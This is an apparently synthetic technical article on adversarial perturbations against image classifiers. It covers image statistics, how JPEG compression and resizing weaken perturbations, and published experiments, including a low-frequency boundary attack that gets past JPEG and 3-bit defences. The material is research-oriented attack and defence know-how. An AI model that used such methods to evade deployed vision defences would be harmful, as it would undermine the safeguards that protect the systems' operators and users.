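# Adversarial image perturbations that look natural: survival under compression, detection and visibility

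## Adversarial perturbations and the statistics of natural images

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that causes a neural network to make an error, such as mislabeling a photograph it had labeled correctly. A person comparing the two pictures may see no difference. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) trace the finding to papers from 2013 and 2014.

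Most adversarial perturbations look like fine static when isolated and amplified. Compression and resizing often destroy this static, and photographs contain little of it. Some researchers have therefore tried to give perturbations the smoothness, edges or texture of photographs, hoping that natural-looking perturbations will survive processing better and escape detection more often. Whether they do depends on what "natural-looking" means, and people use the phrase in several ways.

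### Budget, margin and access

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The image is then a list x of those numbers, each between 0 and 1. A perturbation is a second list d of the same length, and the classifier receives x + d. In Guo and colleagues' formulation, a classifier h correctly labels x as y, and the attacker looks for the image closest to x that h labels differently. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one.

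"Closest" requires a measure of distance, and the perturbation budget is the largest distance the attacker may use. An L-infinity budget caps the change to any single number. An L2 budget caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Mean squared error is the squared L2 distance divided by 150,528, so for images of one size it ranks perturbations exactly as L2 does. An L0 budget caps how many numbers may change but does not limit how far each one moves (Dhaliwal and Hambrook, 2019, *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*).

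These budgets allow very different changes. Image files usually store each value in 255 steps. If every number in the example moves by 8 steps, the L-infinity distance is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the L2 distance is about 12.2. Turning a black square of 7 by 7 pixels white, with the rest of the image unchanged, gives nearly the same L2 distance, 12.1, but an L-infinity distance of 1, about thirty times larger. Neither measure depends on how the changes are arranged. Brightening the whole picture by 8 steps gives the same distances as moving each number up or down by 8 steps at random, although only the random change adds static. This is one reason why pixel distances predict poorly what people notice.

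Successful perturbations can be much smaller than this. When Guo and colleagues ran a standard attack on 224 by 224 images, it succeeded every time with an average mean squared error of 0.0000278. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, so this error corresponds to a typical change of about 1.3 steps out of 255.

A small perturbation can change a classifier's answer because its effects add up across the whole image. A classifier scores each class and picks the highest. The margin is the leading score minus the next, so if "cat" scores 9.1 and "dog" 6.4, the margin is 2.7. For small changes the margin responds almost linearly. Each of the image's 150,528 numbers has a slope, and the margin shifts by the sum of each number's change times its slope. An attacker allowed 8 steps (0.031) per number moves each one the full amount in whichever direction lowers the margin. If the slopes have an average size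 of 0.001, an illustrative figure, the margin falls by 0.031 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 4.7, which is enough to make the classifier pick "dog". With random directions the contributions mostly cancel and the margin typically moves by about 0.01, so ordinary noise of the same size is nearly harmless.

The same sum helps explain why the perturbation looks like static. The attacker sets each number according to its own slope, so neighbouring pixels move together only where their slopes agree. Guo and colleagues observe that searches over the full space of perturbations end almost exclusively in fine, pixel-by-pixel solutions.

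In practice the attacker often minimises a margin loss, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, plus a constant κ, with negative values set to zero. The loss is zero only when a wrong class outscores the correct one by at least κ. Setting κ above zero gives the wrong class an extra margin, which is useful if something later weakens the perturbation.

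Calculating the slopes requires access to the model and its parameters, known as white-box access. With query-only, or black-box, access, the attacker can submit images and read the answers, which may be scores for every class or just the winning label. The attacker then has to estimate the slopes by trial and error, and the number of trials generally grows in proportion to the size of the image. According to Guo and colleagues, attacking one standard classifier with the methods of 2018 took as few as 10 slope calculations with white-box access, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 queries with black-box access. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that with full access, and hope that the result also works on the original.

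### What photographs have in common

Almost every possible setting of the 150,528 numbers looks like static. Photographs are a tiny fraction of the possible settings, and they are predictable enough that people can fill in missing parts. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) describes an experiment in which volunteers guessed missing pixels in images with 16 grey levels. Each pixel could carry up to 4 bits of information, but the experimenter estimated from the share of correct guesses that it carried about 1.4.

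Most of that predictability comes from neighbours. Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, measured how brightness varies together at pairs of points in a large collection of small grey photographs. The correlation was highest for adjacent pixels and fell with distance, at about the same rate in every direction and at every place in the image. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, set out an explanation that Daniel Ruderman gave in the 1990s. Two pixels that lie on the same object share its material and its lighting, so they differ little; two pixels on different objects can differ a lot. The average squared difference at distance s is then

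D(s) = P(s) · D_same(s) + [1 − P(s)] · D_different(s),

where P(s) is the probability that both pixels belong to one object. As s grows P(s) shrinks, and the correlation goes with it. The result is an image that changes slowly inside objects and jumps at their borders.

The same fact can also be described in terms of spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across the image. Any image is a sum of waves, ranging from one cycle across the picture to 112 cycles in the 224-pixel example, where light and dark alternate from one pixel to the next. The power spectrum is the amount of the image's energy at each frequency. It is a transform of the pairwise correlations, so it contains the same information.

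The power in photographs falls roughly as one over frequency squared, so a wave of 100 cycles has about a ten-thousandth of the power of a wave of one cycle. Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, took 70 photographs in a New Jersey wood and found an exponent of 1.81, which held over a more than hundredfold range of frequencies. Most later measurements are close to this. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) gives a value close to 2 from 12,000 patches of a standard photograph collection, and *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) gives 2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies for patches of a single landscape. Power falls faster in Randono's collection, with an exponent nearer to 3. The squared law is a good rule of thumb, but the exact exponent depends on the pictures and probably on how one prepares and measures them.

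Photographs have a much smaller share of their variation in fine detail than static does. There are more distinct waves at high frequencies than at low ones, but under the squared law each carries less energy. These effects cancel, so each doubling of frequency holds about the same energy. There are nearly seven doublings from 1 cycle to 112, so the finest one holds about a seventh of a photograph's variation. Static spreads its energy evenly over all waves, and three quarters of them lie in that finest doubling, so it holds about three quarters of static's energy.

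Sparsity is the remaining regularity, and the discrete cosine transform (DCT) is the easiest way into it. The DCT rewrites one colour channel of the example as a weighted sum of 50,176 fixed patterns, as many as there are pixels. Each pattern is a vertical cosine wave multiplied by a horizontal one, and two indices j₁ and j₂, running from 0 to 223, give the number of half-cycles in each direction. The weight of a pattern is its DCT coefficient. To find it, multiply the image X by the pattern, pixel by pixel, and add up:

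V(j₁, j₂) = N(j₁) N(j₂) Σ X(i₁, i₂) cos[π(i₁ + ½)j₁ / 224] cos[π(i₂ + ½)j₂ / 224].

The sum runs over all pixel positions i₁ and i₂, and the factors N keep the total energy unchanged. V(0, 0) is the coefficient of a flat pattern and equals 224 times the average brightness. V(0, 1) measures a single gradual change from light to dark across the picture, or from dark to light if it is negative. V(223, 223) is the coefficient of a pattern that closely resembles a chessboard with pixel-sized squares.

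Because the energy stays the same, an L2 budget is the same in coefficients as in pixels, but an L-infinity budget is not. For example, adding 1 to a single coefficient whose indices are both nonzero creates a perturbation with an L2 size of exactly 1, but changes no pixel value by more than 2/224, or about 2.3 steps out of 255.

A photograph is approximately sparse in these patterns, meaning that a small share of its coefficients are large and the rest are close to zero. JPEG compression depends on this sparsity, and so does the defence that Dhaliwal and Hambrook study. The defence assumes that a classifier will still label an image correctly after it is rebuilt from only its largest coefficients in a closely related transform.

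DCT patterns stretch across the whole picture, which suits broad shading better than a sharp edge in one spot. Wavelets are small patterns, each tied to one place and one scale. A fine wavelet has a coefficient near zero over clear sky and a large one over the edge of a roof. Adcock, Hansen and Roman note that the wavelet coefficients of natural images are far sparser at fine scales than at coarse ones. Simoncelli and Olshausen describe the typical histogram of such local measurements as having a sharp peak at zero and much longer tails than a bell curve. Gaussian static, by contrast, remains Gaussian static in the DCT or in any standard wavelet basis that preserves energy, with its energy spread evenly over all the coefficients.

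### Smooth, statistically matched, or drawn from a model

Smoothness is the simplest of the things people mean by "natural-looking". A smooth perturbation changes slowly from pixel to pixel, so its energy is concentrated at low frequencies. You can make one by filling a small low-frequency corner of the DCT table with random numbers, setting everything else to zero, and transforming back. With a corner of 7 by 7 coefficients, the finest pattern has three cycles across the picture, and the perturbation looks like soft blotches, each at least about 40 pixels wide.

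The blotches are easy to tell from a photograph because they lack the regularities described above. A photograph has some power at every frequency, but the blotches have none beyond the corner, which makes them too smooth to be natural by the measure of the power spectrum. They also lack a photograph's borders, where brightness jumps.

A stricter meaning of "natural" is that the perturbation matches the statistics of photographs. How strict this is depends on which statistics are matched. Randono matches only the power spectrum, by splitting static into waves, dividing each by the appropriate power of its frequency, and transforming the result back into an image. The output looks like clouds. Simoncelli and Olshausen show a similar sample and point out that it has no edges or contours. They also flatten a photograph's spectrum until all frequencies have equal power, and the lines and edges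 remain. The spectrum therefore largely lacks the information that makes a scene recognisable. Batterman and Woodward argue that pairwise statistics can indicate whether two pixels belong to the same object, but that telling a dog from a cat requires relationships among larger groups of pixels.

A simple way to add edges is the "dead leaves" model, which drops random shapes on top of one another until they cover the canvas. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) describes how the right distribution of shape sizes yields a power-law spectrum like that of photographs, and *VibrantLeaves* (2025) credits the model with reproducing both the scaling and the effect of edges. The resulting images still look more like piles of cut paper than photographs.

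In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) indirectly measured how much these imitations lack. They trained image-recognition networks only on synthetic pictures, then fitted a simple classifier on top of each and tested it on 100 categories of real photographs. Training on noise that matched the spectrum, colours and wavelet histograms of photographs gave 56.0% accuracy, compared with 38.3% for dead leaves and 10.8% for a network with no training. Real photographs from a different collection gave 76.0%. Accuracy is not a direct measure of resemblance, because Baradad and colleagues found that the variety of the training images matters as well as their realism. Still, the matched noise clearly has much of the structure of photographs, though much is also missing.

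In the strictest sense, a natural-looking perturbation is the output of a generative network that has learned from photographs and produces new pictures like them. These pictures need not be smooth, since a convincing image of gravel is full of fine detail. Training matters because a generator with random weights also produces images, but Baradad and colleagues found that images from the default version of one such generator had no fine detail.

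The phrase may also describe either the perturbation d or the finished image x + d, and one can be natural without the other. Suppose d is a faint photograph of an unrelated scene. Adding it leaves the power spectrum close to the usual law, because the powers of unrelated images add. But both scenes show through at every point, like a double exposure, whereas in the world a near object hides what is behind it. If x + d is instead the original photograph shifted sideways by one pixel, the finished image is perfectly natural, but d is a tracing of the picture's edges, except for horizontal ones, and can exceed an 8-step budget many times over at a strong vertical edge. Generative models normally constrain the finished image, so their output may not satisfy any pixel budget, while a smoothness rule or a matched spectrum usually applies to d.

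An unmodified photograph that a classifier gets wrong does not contain an adversarial perturbation. For example, a classifier may label a dog in an odd pose as a cat. The photograph is natural in every sense above, but no one has added anything to it, so there is no d to measure against a budget. The definition of an adversarial perturbation also requires that the model label the original image correctly, which it does not do here. A method that removes perturbations has nothing to remove from such a photograph, and a detector of altered images should let it pass even though the label is wrong.

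## What compression and resizing do to a perturbation

Images usually change before they reach a classifier. Websites recompress uploads, and software resizes pictures because most classifiers accept only one size. A perturbation survives this processing if the classifier still makes the error afterwards. JPEG is the usual compression format for photographs, and its arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

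### How JPEG rounds an image

A JPEG encoder, the program that compresses the image, first replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with one brightness value (luminance) and two colour values (chrominance). Luminance is 0.299 of the red value plus 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. People see fine detail less well in colour than in brightness, so the encoder usually halves the width and height of the two chrominance channels. This halving is the default in *jcparam.c*, a settings file in the Linux distribution Debian's copy of the Independent JPEG Group's compression library.

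Next the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which makes 784 luminance blocks for a 224-pixel image. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the encoder subtracts 128 from each to make mid-grey zero. It applies the DCT described earlier to each block, with 8 in place of 224. The JPEG standard, CCITT's *Rec. T.81* (1992), labels the coefficients S(u, v), where u and v run from 0 to 7. S(0, 0) is eight times the block's average value, and S(7, 7) is the coefficient of the finest pattern.

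Up to this point the encoder has discarded almost nothing from the luminance channel. The loss comes from quantisation, in which the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The decoder, which rebuilds the image, multiplies by the step again. A coefficient S therefore comes back as

S′ = Q · round(S / Q),

where Q is the step for that pattern. If Q is 50, a coefficient of 20 comes back as 0 and a coefficient of 30 comes back as 50.

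The standard includes an example table of steps, which CCITT bases on experiments about what viewers can see. For quality settings q from 50 to 100, the library scales this table to (200 − 2q)% of its original values. At the default quality of 75, this roughly halves every step. The step for the lowest luminance frequency falls from 16 to 8, and the step for the highest falls from 99 to 50. The other halved steps lie between 5 and 61 and mostly grow with frequency. Other programs may use other tables, so two files saved at "quality 75" may have been rounded differently.

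### Equal budgets, unequal survival

Suppose an image is a uniform grey, so all its coefficients except S(0, 0) are zero. An attacker changes every pixel by exactly 8 grey levels, up or down, and changes red, green and blue by the same amount so that only the luminance changes. All such perturbations have the same L-infinity and L2 norms.

Raising every pixel by eight grey levels brightens the picture evenly and raises S(0, 0) by 64 in each block, which is eight whole steps. Rounding preserves a change of whole steps, whatever the image's own coefficient is, so the shift survives. Even a shift of one grey level would survive, since it adds 8 to the coefficient, exactly one step.

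If the direction is random at each pixel, the result is static. The DCT preserves energy and spreads static evenly, so each of the 64 coefficients is a random number with a standard deviation of 8. The highest-frequency coefficient rounds to zero unless its size exceeds 25, which is half its step. This threshold is more than three standard deviations, so the coefficient survives in roughly one block in 560, or once or twice in the whole image. Half the step is larger than 8 for 43 of the 64 patterns, so a typical coefficient in those patterns rounds to zero. Most of the static that survives is in the 21 lower-frequency patterns.

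Compression removes even more of the static if the directions also differ between red, green and blue. Averaging the three into luminance cuts the standard deviation from 8 to about 5.3. Averaging each 2 by 2 square of the chrominance channels reduces theirs to about 2.5, well below 4.5, which is half the smallest chrominance quantization step.

JPEG does not always remove high frequencies. Even a pixel-sized checkerboard, the finest pattern an image can hold, can partly survive. If its changes alternate between +8 and −8, about two-thirds of its energy falls on the coefficient S(7, 7), which is about 52.5. That is more than half the quantization step of 50, so it rounds to 50. The other coefficients all round to zero; the largest is about 18 and would need to be at least 23 to be kept. After decoding, each block still contains a checkerboard, about 12 grey levels strong in the middle and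 less than 1 at the corners, with about 61% of the original energy.

The amplitude also matters. A checkerboard of 3 grey levels has a highest coefficient of 19.7 and disappears. At 4 grey levels the coefficient is 26.3, which rounds up to 50, so JPEG nearly doubles it. At quality 45 the step grows to 110, which erases even the checkerboard of 8 grey levels.

Frequency determines the size of the quantization step, but a perturbation survives rounding only if enough of its energy falls on one coefficient. The static loses more than the checkerboard, although the two have equal energy, because its energy is spread across 64 coefficients.

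### Why the photograph's own detail matters

A plain grey image makes JPEG look more effective than it is. In a photograph the encoder rounds the sum of the image's coefficient c and the perturbation's coefficient p, and the change that comes out is

Q · [round((c + p) / Q) − round(c / Q)].

When Q = 50 and p = 8, the perturbation vanishes if c is 0 or 10, because c and c + p both round to 0. If c is 20, the clean coefficient rounds to 0 but the perturbed one, 28, rounds to 50, so rounding increases the change from 8 to 50.

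In a busy part of a photograph, coefficients vary so much from block to block that they may fall almost anywhere between two rounding points. If every position is equally likely and the rounding points are 50 apart, a change of 8 alters the rounded value in 8/50, or 16%, of the blocks, and shifts it by 50 each time. The average change is still 0.16 × 50 = 8, so rounding makes the perturbation much more erratic without weakening it on average.

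JPEG compression removes high-frequency changes mainly where the image's own high-frequency coefficients are near zero, as they are in clear sky, plain walls and blurred backgrounds. In most photographs, most of these coefficients are near zero. Grass and gravel are exceptions, so JPEG removes fine noise less thoroughly there.

Whether a smooth perturbation survives compression depends much less on the photograph. A blotch 40 pixels wide spans five blocks, so within each block it is nearly flat or slopes gently. Almost all its energy is therefore in the coefficients with the smallest quantization steps, which are between 5 and 8.

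### Resizing

Careful software shrinks an image by applying a low-pass filter, which weakens fine patterns, and then resampling the result at fewer points. The simplest version replaces each square of k by k pixels with its average.

If the changes to the pixels are independent, the average of k² of them has a standard deviation k times smaller. Static of 8 grey levels falls to 4 when the width and height halve, and to 2 when they shrink to a quarter. For a wave with f cycles across N pixels, averaging along the wave multiplies the amplitude by

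G(f) = sin(πfk / N) / [k · sin(πf / N)].

With N = 224 and k = 4, a wave of 3 cycles keeps 99.6% of its amplitude, a wave of 28 cycles keeps 65%, and a wave of 56 cycles disappears. The soft blotches from the previous section have at most 3 cycles across the picture, so they pass almost unchanged.

Averaging each 2 by 2 square removes the checkerboard that survived JPEG, because every square contains two changes of +8 and two of −8, which cancel. Static keeps half its amplitude, so it survives averaging better than the checkerboard, the reverse of what happened under JPEG. CCITT's example of a filter for shrinking images also removes the checkerboard, because it counts each pixel twice and each of its two neighbours once, so the alternating values add up to zero.

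Crude resizing software skips the filter and keeps, say, every second pixel in each direction. If the perturbation is a checkerboard of +8 and −8, the pixels it keeps all have the same sign, so the smaller picture is evenly brighter or darker by 8 grey levels.

This effect is called aliasing, and it also occurs with patterns other than checkerboards. If software keeps every second pixel of a 224-pixel row, a wave of 109 cycles and a wave of 3 cycles can have identical values at the 112 remaining pixels. Some fine static in the large image therefore becomes smooth shading in the small one. Common interpolation methods can also cause aliasing when they use only the four nearest pixels and the image shrinks by a large factor. Two resizing routines with the same target size may therefore give different survival rates, so testers need to record which one they used.

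Enlarging an image spreads each change over more pixels, so a pattern that alternated every pixel may now alternate every two or three. The classifier then receives a different pattern from the one the attacker chose, even though enlarging does not average out any of the changes.

### When the error survives

Whether the wrong label persists depends on how much of the perturbation survives and how strongly the classifier responds to what remains. The margin calculation from the previous section accounts for both. If m(x) is the clean image's margin and gᵢ is the slope of the margin with respect to pixel value i, a perturbation that changes each pixel value by dᵢ lowers the margin by P = −Σ gᵢ dᵢ. The label changes when P exceeds m(x).

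Now let T stand for the processing. The classifier receives T(x + d), so the perturbation that counts is the difference e = T(x + d) − T(x). If g′ᵢ are the slopes at the processed clean image, the remaining push is −Σ g′ᵢ eᵢ, and the error survives roughly when

−Σ g′ᵢ eᵢ > m(T(x)).

The condition becomes simpler if the processing acts as a filter and hardly affects the classifier's reading of the clean image. The margin and the slopes then stay about the same, and the push splits into a part P(f) from each frequency f. If the filter multiplies that frequency by G(f), the condition is approximately

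Σ G(f) P(f) > m(x).

In words, the part of the push that passes the filter must exceed the clean margin.

The earlier cat image has a margin of 2.7 over "dog". Suppose a filter passes 95% of low frequencies and 20% of high ones. A perturbation with a push of 4.7, of which 0.9 comes from low frequencies and 3.8 from high ones, keeps 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 3.8 = 1.6 after the filter, so the label returns to "cat". Another with a push of only 3.2, of which 2.9 comes from low frequencies and 0.3 from high ones, keeps 0.95 × 2.9 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 2.8, so the label stays "dog". With the same shape, the first perturbation would have to be about 1.7 times as large to keep the label at "dog", which would raise an 8-step budget to more than 13.

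These formulas are approximate because they assume that the margin changes linearly between the clean and the perturbed image. The DeepFool attack, described in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), makes the same approximation. It repeatedly treats the boundary between two classes as flat and steps straight to it. If the boundary were truly flat, the step's L2 length would equal the margin divided by the L2 norm of the margin's gradient. The resulting perturbation is small because it pushes the margin only just past zero, so a filter that weakens it even slightly can undo the misclassification.

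The fuller condition also covers effects that can't be modeled as filtering. Processing can shift or enlarge the perturbation so that its pattern no longer matches the slopes, which reduces the push even if the perturbation loses no energy. Processing can also lower the clean image's margin, which helps the attacker.

### The first experiments

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the destruction rate in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. It covers only the images that a classifier labels correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed, and gives the share of them that the classifier labels correctly again after processing. The survival rate is one minus the destruction rate.

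They printed clean and perturbed images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone, and cropped the pictures out automatically. The classifier was Inception v3, a standard network for the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photograph collection. They made the perturbations with three attacks. The fast method is the one-step attack from the previous section, which moves every value by the full budget. The basic iterative method takes many steps of one grey level and recalculates the slopes after each. The least-likely-class method takes similar small steps towards the class to which the classifier gave the lowest probability.

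Each test used 102 images. In one version Kurakin and colleagues chose them at random, and in the other they took only images that the classifier got right when clean and confidently wrong when perturbed. These are the destruction rates for the second version, with the budget in grey levels:

| Attack | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
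| Basic iterative | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

Perturbations with larger budgets survived better, and those from the crudest attack survived best. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods rely on subtler adjustments, which the printer and camera destroy.

With the fast method, images on which the attack was confident stayed adversarial more often than randomly chosen images at every budget, as expected when the wrong class has a larger lead. Both iterative methods had a higher destruction rate on the confident images at every budget. For the basic method at budget 16, the rate was 60.0%, compared with 40.4% for random images. With about a hundred images per test, a difference of a few points means little, but the direction was the same in all eight comparisons for these two methods. Under the survival condition,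 this would happen if most of the extra confidence came from parts of the perturbation that do not survive.

Kurakin and colleagues then applied simpler changes digitally to 1,000 images, at budget 16. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative perturbations, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. These rates are low because a brightness change leaves the perturbation as it was and a contrast change rescales it together with the photograph. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods, but none of them destroyed every perturbation.

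Changing an object's distance from the camera resizes it in the image. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) applies the same measure to physical objects at varying distances and concludes that the change in scale severely disrupts most attacks.

The blog post *Thoughts on “Adversarial examples in the physical world”* points out that the destruction rate counts a perturbation as surviving if the label is still wrong, even if it is a different wrong label. That is enough for an untargeted attack, but an attack meant to produce the label "dog" fails if the processed image is classified as "fox". Survival rates for targeted attacks should therefore count only the intended label.

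Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, kept the JPEG quality at 75 and varied the perturbation budget. They used the fast method to attack OverFeat, an earlier ImageNet network, on ImageNet's validation images. OverFeat labelled 58% of the clean images correctly. With a budget of 1 grey level, its accuracy fell to 23%, and JPEG brought it back to 48%. With a budget of 5 it fell to 11% and recovered to 26%, and with a budget of 10 it fell to 9% and recovered to 17%. JPEG therefore restored about 71% of the lost accuracy at a budget of 1, 32% at 5 and 16% at 10.

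Dziugaite and colleagues started from the idea that photographs occupy a small region of the space of all possible images and that perturbations push them out of it. Most image collections consist of JPEG files, so JPEG compression might push a perturbed image back. This worked only for small perturbations, and they report that they do not know why.

Rounding is a likely reason. Static of 1 grey level produces coefficients with a standard deviation of 1, but at quality 75 a coefficient must reach 2.5 to survive rounding even at the smallest luminance step. Almost all of the static should therefore vanish in the smooth parts of a photograph. Static of 10 grey levels produces coefficients easily large enough to survive at many of the smaller steps. The fast method's perturbations are not pure static, since neighbouring slopes sometimes agree, so the real loss is probably smaller than this estimate.

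They also tested whether any disturbance the size of JPEG's would spoil an attack. They took the small changes that JPEG made to each perturbed image, shuffled them at random among the pixels, and added them to the perturbed image instead of compressing it. Accuracy at the smallest budget fell from 23% to 7%, so the benefit of JPEG depends on where and in which direction it changes the pixels. The size of the fall is harder to explain, because under the linear account shuffled noise should move the margin very little.

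In 2017, Guo and colleagues tested five input transformations as defences against four attacks on ResNet-50, another ImageNet network. The attacker knew the network but not the transformation. One transformation was JPEG compression at quality 75. Another reduced every pixel value to 3 bits, or eight levels. This rounds pixels instead of DCT coefficients, so the rounding step does not depend on frequency. Two more rebuilt the image from a model of what clean images look like.

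Cropping and enlarging did best in this first test. Guo and colleagues took 30 crops of 90 by 90 pixels from each 224-pixel image, enlarged each crop to full size and averaged the network's predictions. The network then labelled 40–60% of the perturbed images correctly, out of a maximum of 76% that they could expect. Enlarging a crop about two and a half times removes little of the perturbation inside it, so the most likely explanation is that the pattern no longer matched the slopes. But the network had been trained on crops at varying scales, which Guo and colleagues note favoured cropping over the other defences.

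They therefore retrained the network on images that had gone through each kind of processing, and every defence worked much better against the old perturbations. They then let the attacker target the retrained networks, still without access to the processing. JPEG and the 3-bit reduction were weak against these new attacks. With the cropping defence, the network still labelled between 41% and 50% of images correctly when the perturbation's L2 size was 6% of the image's, compared with 65% on clean images. An attacker who also knows the processing can optimise through it, including JPEG, so none of these figures is a guaranteed level of protection.

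JPEG2000 is a later format that uses wavelets instead of the DCT and does not cut the image into small blocks. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel, 2018) compared the two formats on 1,000 images with Inception v3. The attacks were the fast method at budgets of 5, 10 and 20 and the basic iterative method at 15.

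When Aydemir and colleagues used the strongest compression their tools allowed, JPEG2000 gave higher accuracy than JPEG in every comparison. Against the iterative attack, for example, accuracy rose from 1.6% without compression to 51.1% with JPEG2000 and 22.9% with JPEG. But the JPEG2000 files were about 5 kilobytes and the JPEG files 9 to 11.5, so JPEG2000 was also compressing the images more. Aydemir and colleagues also do not give the classifier's accuracy on compressed clean images, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost to such heavy compression itself.

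They also compared the formats at equal distortion, measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). PSNR is 20 · log₁₀(255 / r) decibels, where r is the root-mean-square difference between two images in grey levels, so higher values mean closer copies. They say in their discussion that JPEG did better at equal PSNR, but their reported figures are mixed. JPEG2000 was ahead in nine of the sixteen comparisons, JPEG in six, and one was a tie.

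The PSNR figures are more useful for judging how much compression a defence needs. Aydemir and colleagues measured PSNR against the perturbed image, so removing the perturbation counts as distortion. If a perturbation moves every value by 10, removing it and changing nothing else gives a PSNR of 28.1 decibels. An encoder that has to stay above that level must keep some of the perturbation. At a perturbation budget of 10, accuracy with JPEG was 26.0% at 31 decibels, barely above the 24.4% without compression, and rose to 31.9% at 28 decibels and 45.7% at 25. For a budget of 5, the corresponding limit is 34.2 decibels, and JPEG at 31 decibels raised accuracy from 22.1% to 36.9%.

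## Perturbations confined to low frequencies

JPEG compression and resizing leave a smooth perturbation almost intact. This helps an attacker only if the perturbation can also change the classifier's prediction without being much larger. Unconstrained attacks nearly always produce fine patterns, which might mean that smooth perturbations do not work. In 2018 Guo and colleagues tested this by restricting the attack to low frequencies.

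### Searching one corner of the DCT table

Suppose an image is d pixels wide and d pixels high (d is the width here, and Δ is the perturbation). Guo and colleagues pick a fraction r and keep only the corner of the DCT table where both indices are below rd. The attacker chooses the numbers v in this corner, and every other coefficient is zero:

V(j₁, j₂) = v(j₁, j₂) if j₁ < rd and j₂ < rd, and 0 otherwise.

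The inverse DCT turns V into Δ. Each colour channel has its own corner, so the attacker chooses 3(rd)² coefficients. With d = 224 and r = 1/8, the corner is 28 by 28, so the attacker chooses 2,352 coefficients instead of 150,528. The finest remaining pattern takes about 8 pixels to go from light to dark, roughly the width of a JPEG block.

To improve the perturbation, the attacker needs the slope of the loss ℓ with respect to each number in v. The pixel slopes supply it:

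∂ℓ/∂v = the rd × rd corner of DCT(∂ℓ/∂Δ).

The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the pixels as usual, takes its DCT and discards the coefficients outside the low-frequency corner. The rest of the attack stays the same.

They applied this to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises the margin loss plus a penalty on the size of the perturbation. The typical change in this table is the root-mean-square change in grey levels:

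| r | Numbers to choose | Mean squared error | Typical change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no restriction) | 150,528 | 0.0000278 | 1.3 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.0000694 | 2.1 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 0.000161 | 3.2 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 0.000156 | 3.2 | 56.0% |

At r = 1/8 the attack still succeeded on every image, with a mean squared error 2.5 times as large. At r = 1/32, where only very soft blotches remain, it failed on almost half the images. The error at r = 1/32 was no larger than at r = 1/16, probably because the average covers only the images on which the attack succeeded.

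These figures also give a rough idea of how the network's slopes divide between coarse and fine patterns. Under DeepFool's flat-boundary approximation, halving the L2 norm of the slopes doubles the L2 size of the perturbation an attacker needs. An attacker confined to the corner can use only the slopes there, so the squared size grows by the ratio of the sum of all squared slopes to the sum in the corner. A ratio of 2.5 means the corner holds about 40% of the total squared slopes.

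The corner contains 1.6% of the coefficients, so static would have 1.6% of its energy there. A photograph that follows the squared law has somewhat more than half of its energy there. By this estimate, the network's slopes resemble a photograph more than static. The unconstrained perturbation still looks like static because the other 60% of its energy lies in finer patterns.

A perturbation with r = 1/8 should survive JPEG's rounding fairly well, because raising a whole block by 2.1 grey levels amounts to about two quantisation steps at quality 75. But the Carlini-Wagner attack, like DeepFool, minimises the size of a successful perturbation, so even a small loss could make the attack fail unless κ is well above zero.

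### Fewer queries, and a test against JPEG

Guo and colleagues tested JPEG with the boundary attack, a query attack that uses only the classifier's top label. It starts from random noise that the classifier already gets wrong. At each iteration it takes a random step, moves slightly closer to the original photograph, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. The low-frequency version draws its random steps from the low-frequency corner of the DCT table.

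Random steps from the low-frequency corner are more likely to be useful than unrestricted ones. In a test that added random noise of equal L2 size to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, noise with r of about 1/8 changed the label most often, and noise spread over all frequencies changed it least often. This agrees with the estimate above that a random step in the corner typically moves the margin about five times as far as an unrestricted step of the same size.

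An attack counted as successful once the mean squared error fell to 0.001, a typical change of about 8 grey levels. The original attack needed a median of 4,020 queries, and the low-frequency version, which also chose r separately for each image, needed 1,128.

Part of this gain is unrelated to frequency. The original attack used two queries per iteration, while the low-frequency version needed only one because it fixed one of its step sizes. The median number of iterations fell from about 2,010 to 1,128, a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.6 for queries. A second query attack, which estimates the slopes of the loss from its values at random nearby points, also improved by a factor of 1.8, with the median falling from 22,389 queries to 12,444 in a targeted attack with r = 1/2.

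A defence then processed every image before it reached the classifier, either by compressing it as a JPEG at quality 75 or by reducing each colour value to 3 bits. The original boundary attack made no progress against either defence. The low-frequency version reduced the average error to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries, although the attacker did not know which defence was in use.

Each query passed through the defence, so the attack kept only candidates that still fooled the classifier after JPEG compression. The result therefore does not show that a perturbation made without feedback from compressed images would survive. Testing that would require making the perturbation against the undefended classifier and compressing the image afterwards. Low frequencies alone may not be enough in such a test, since SimBA-DCT, a later query attack that adds DCT patterns one at a time, produces perturbations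 that survive poorly.

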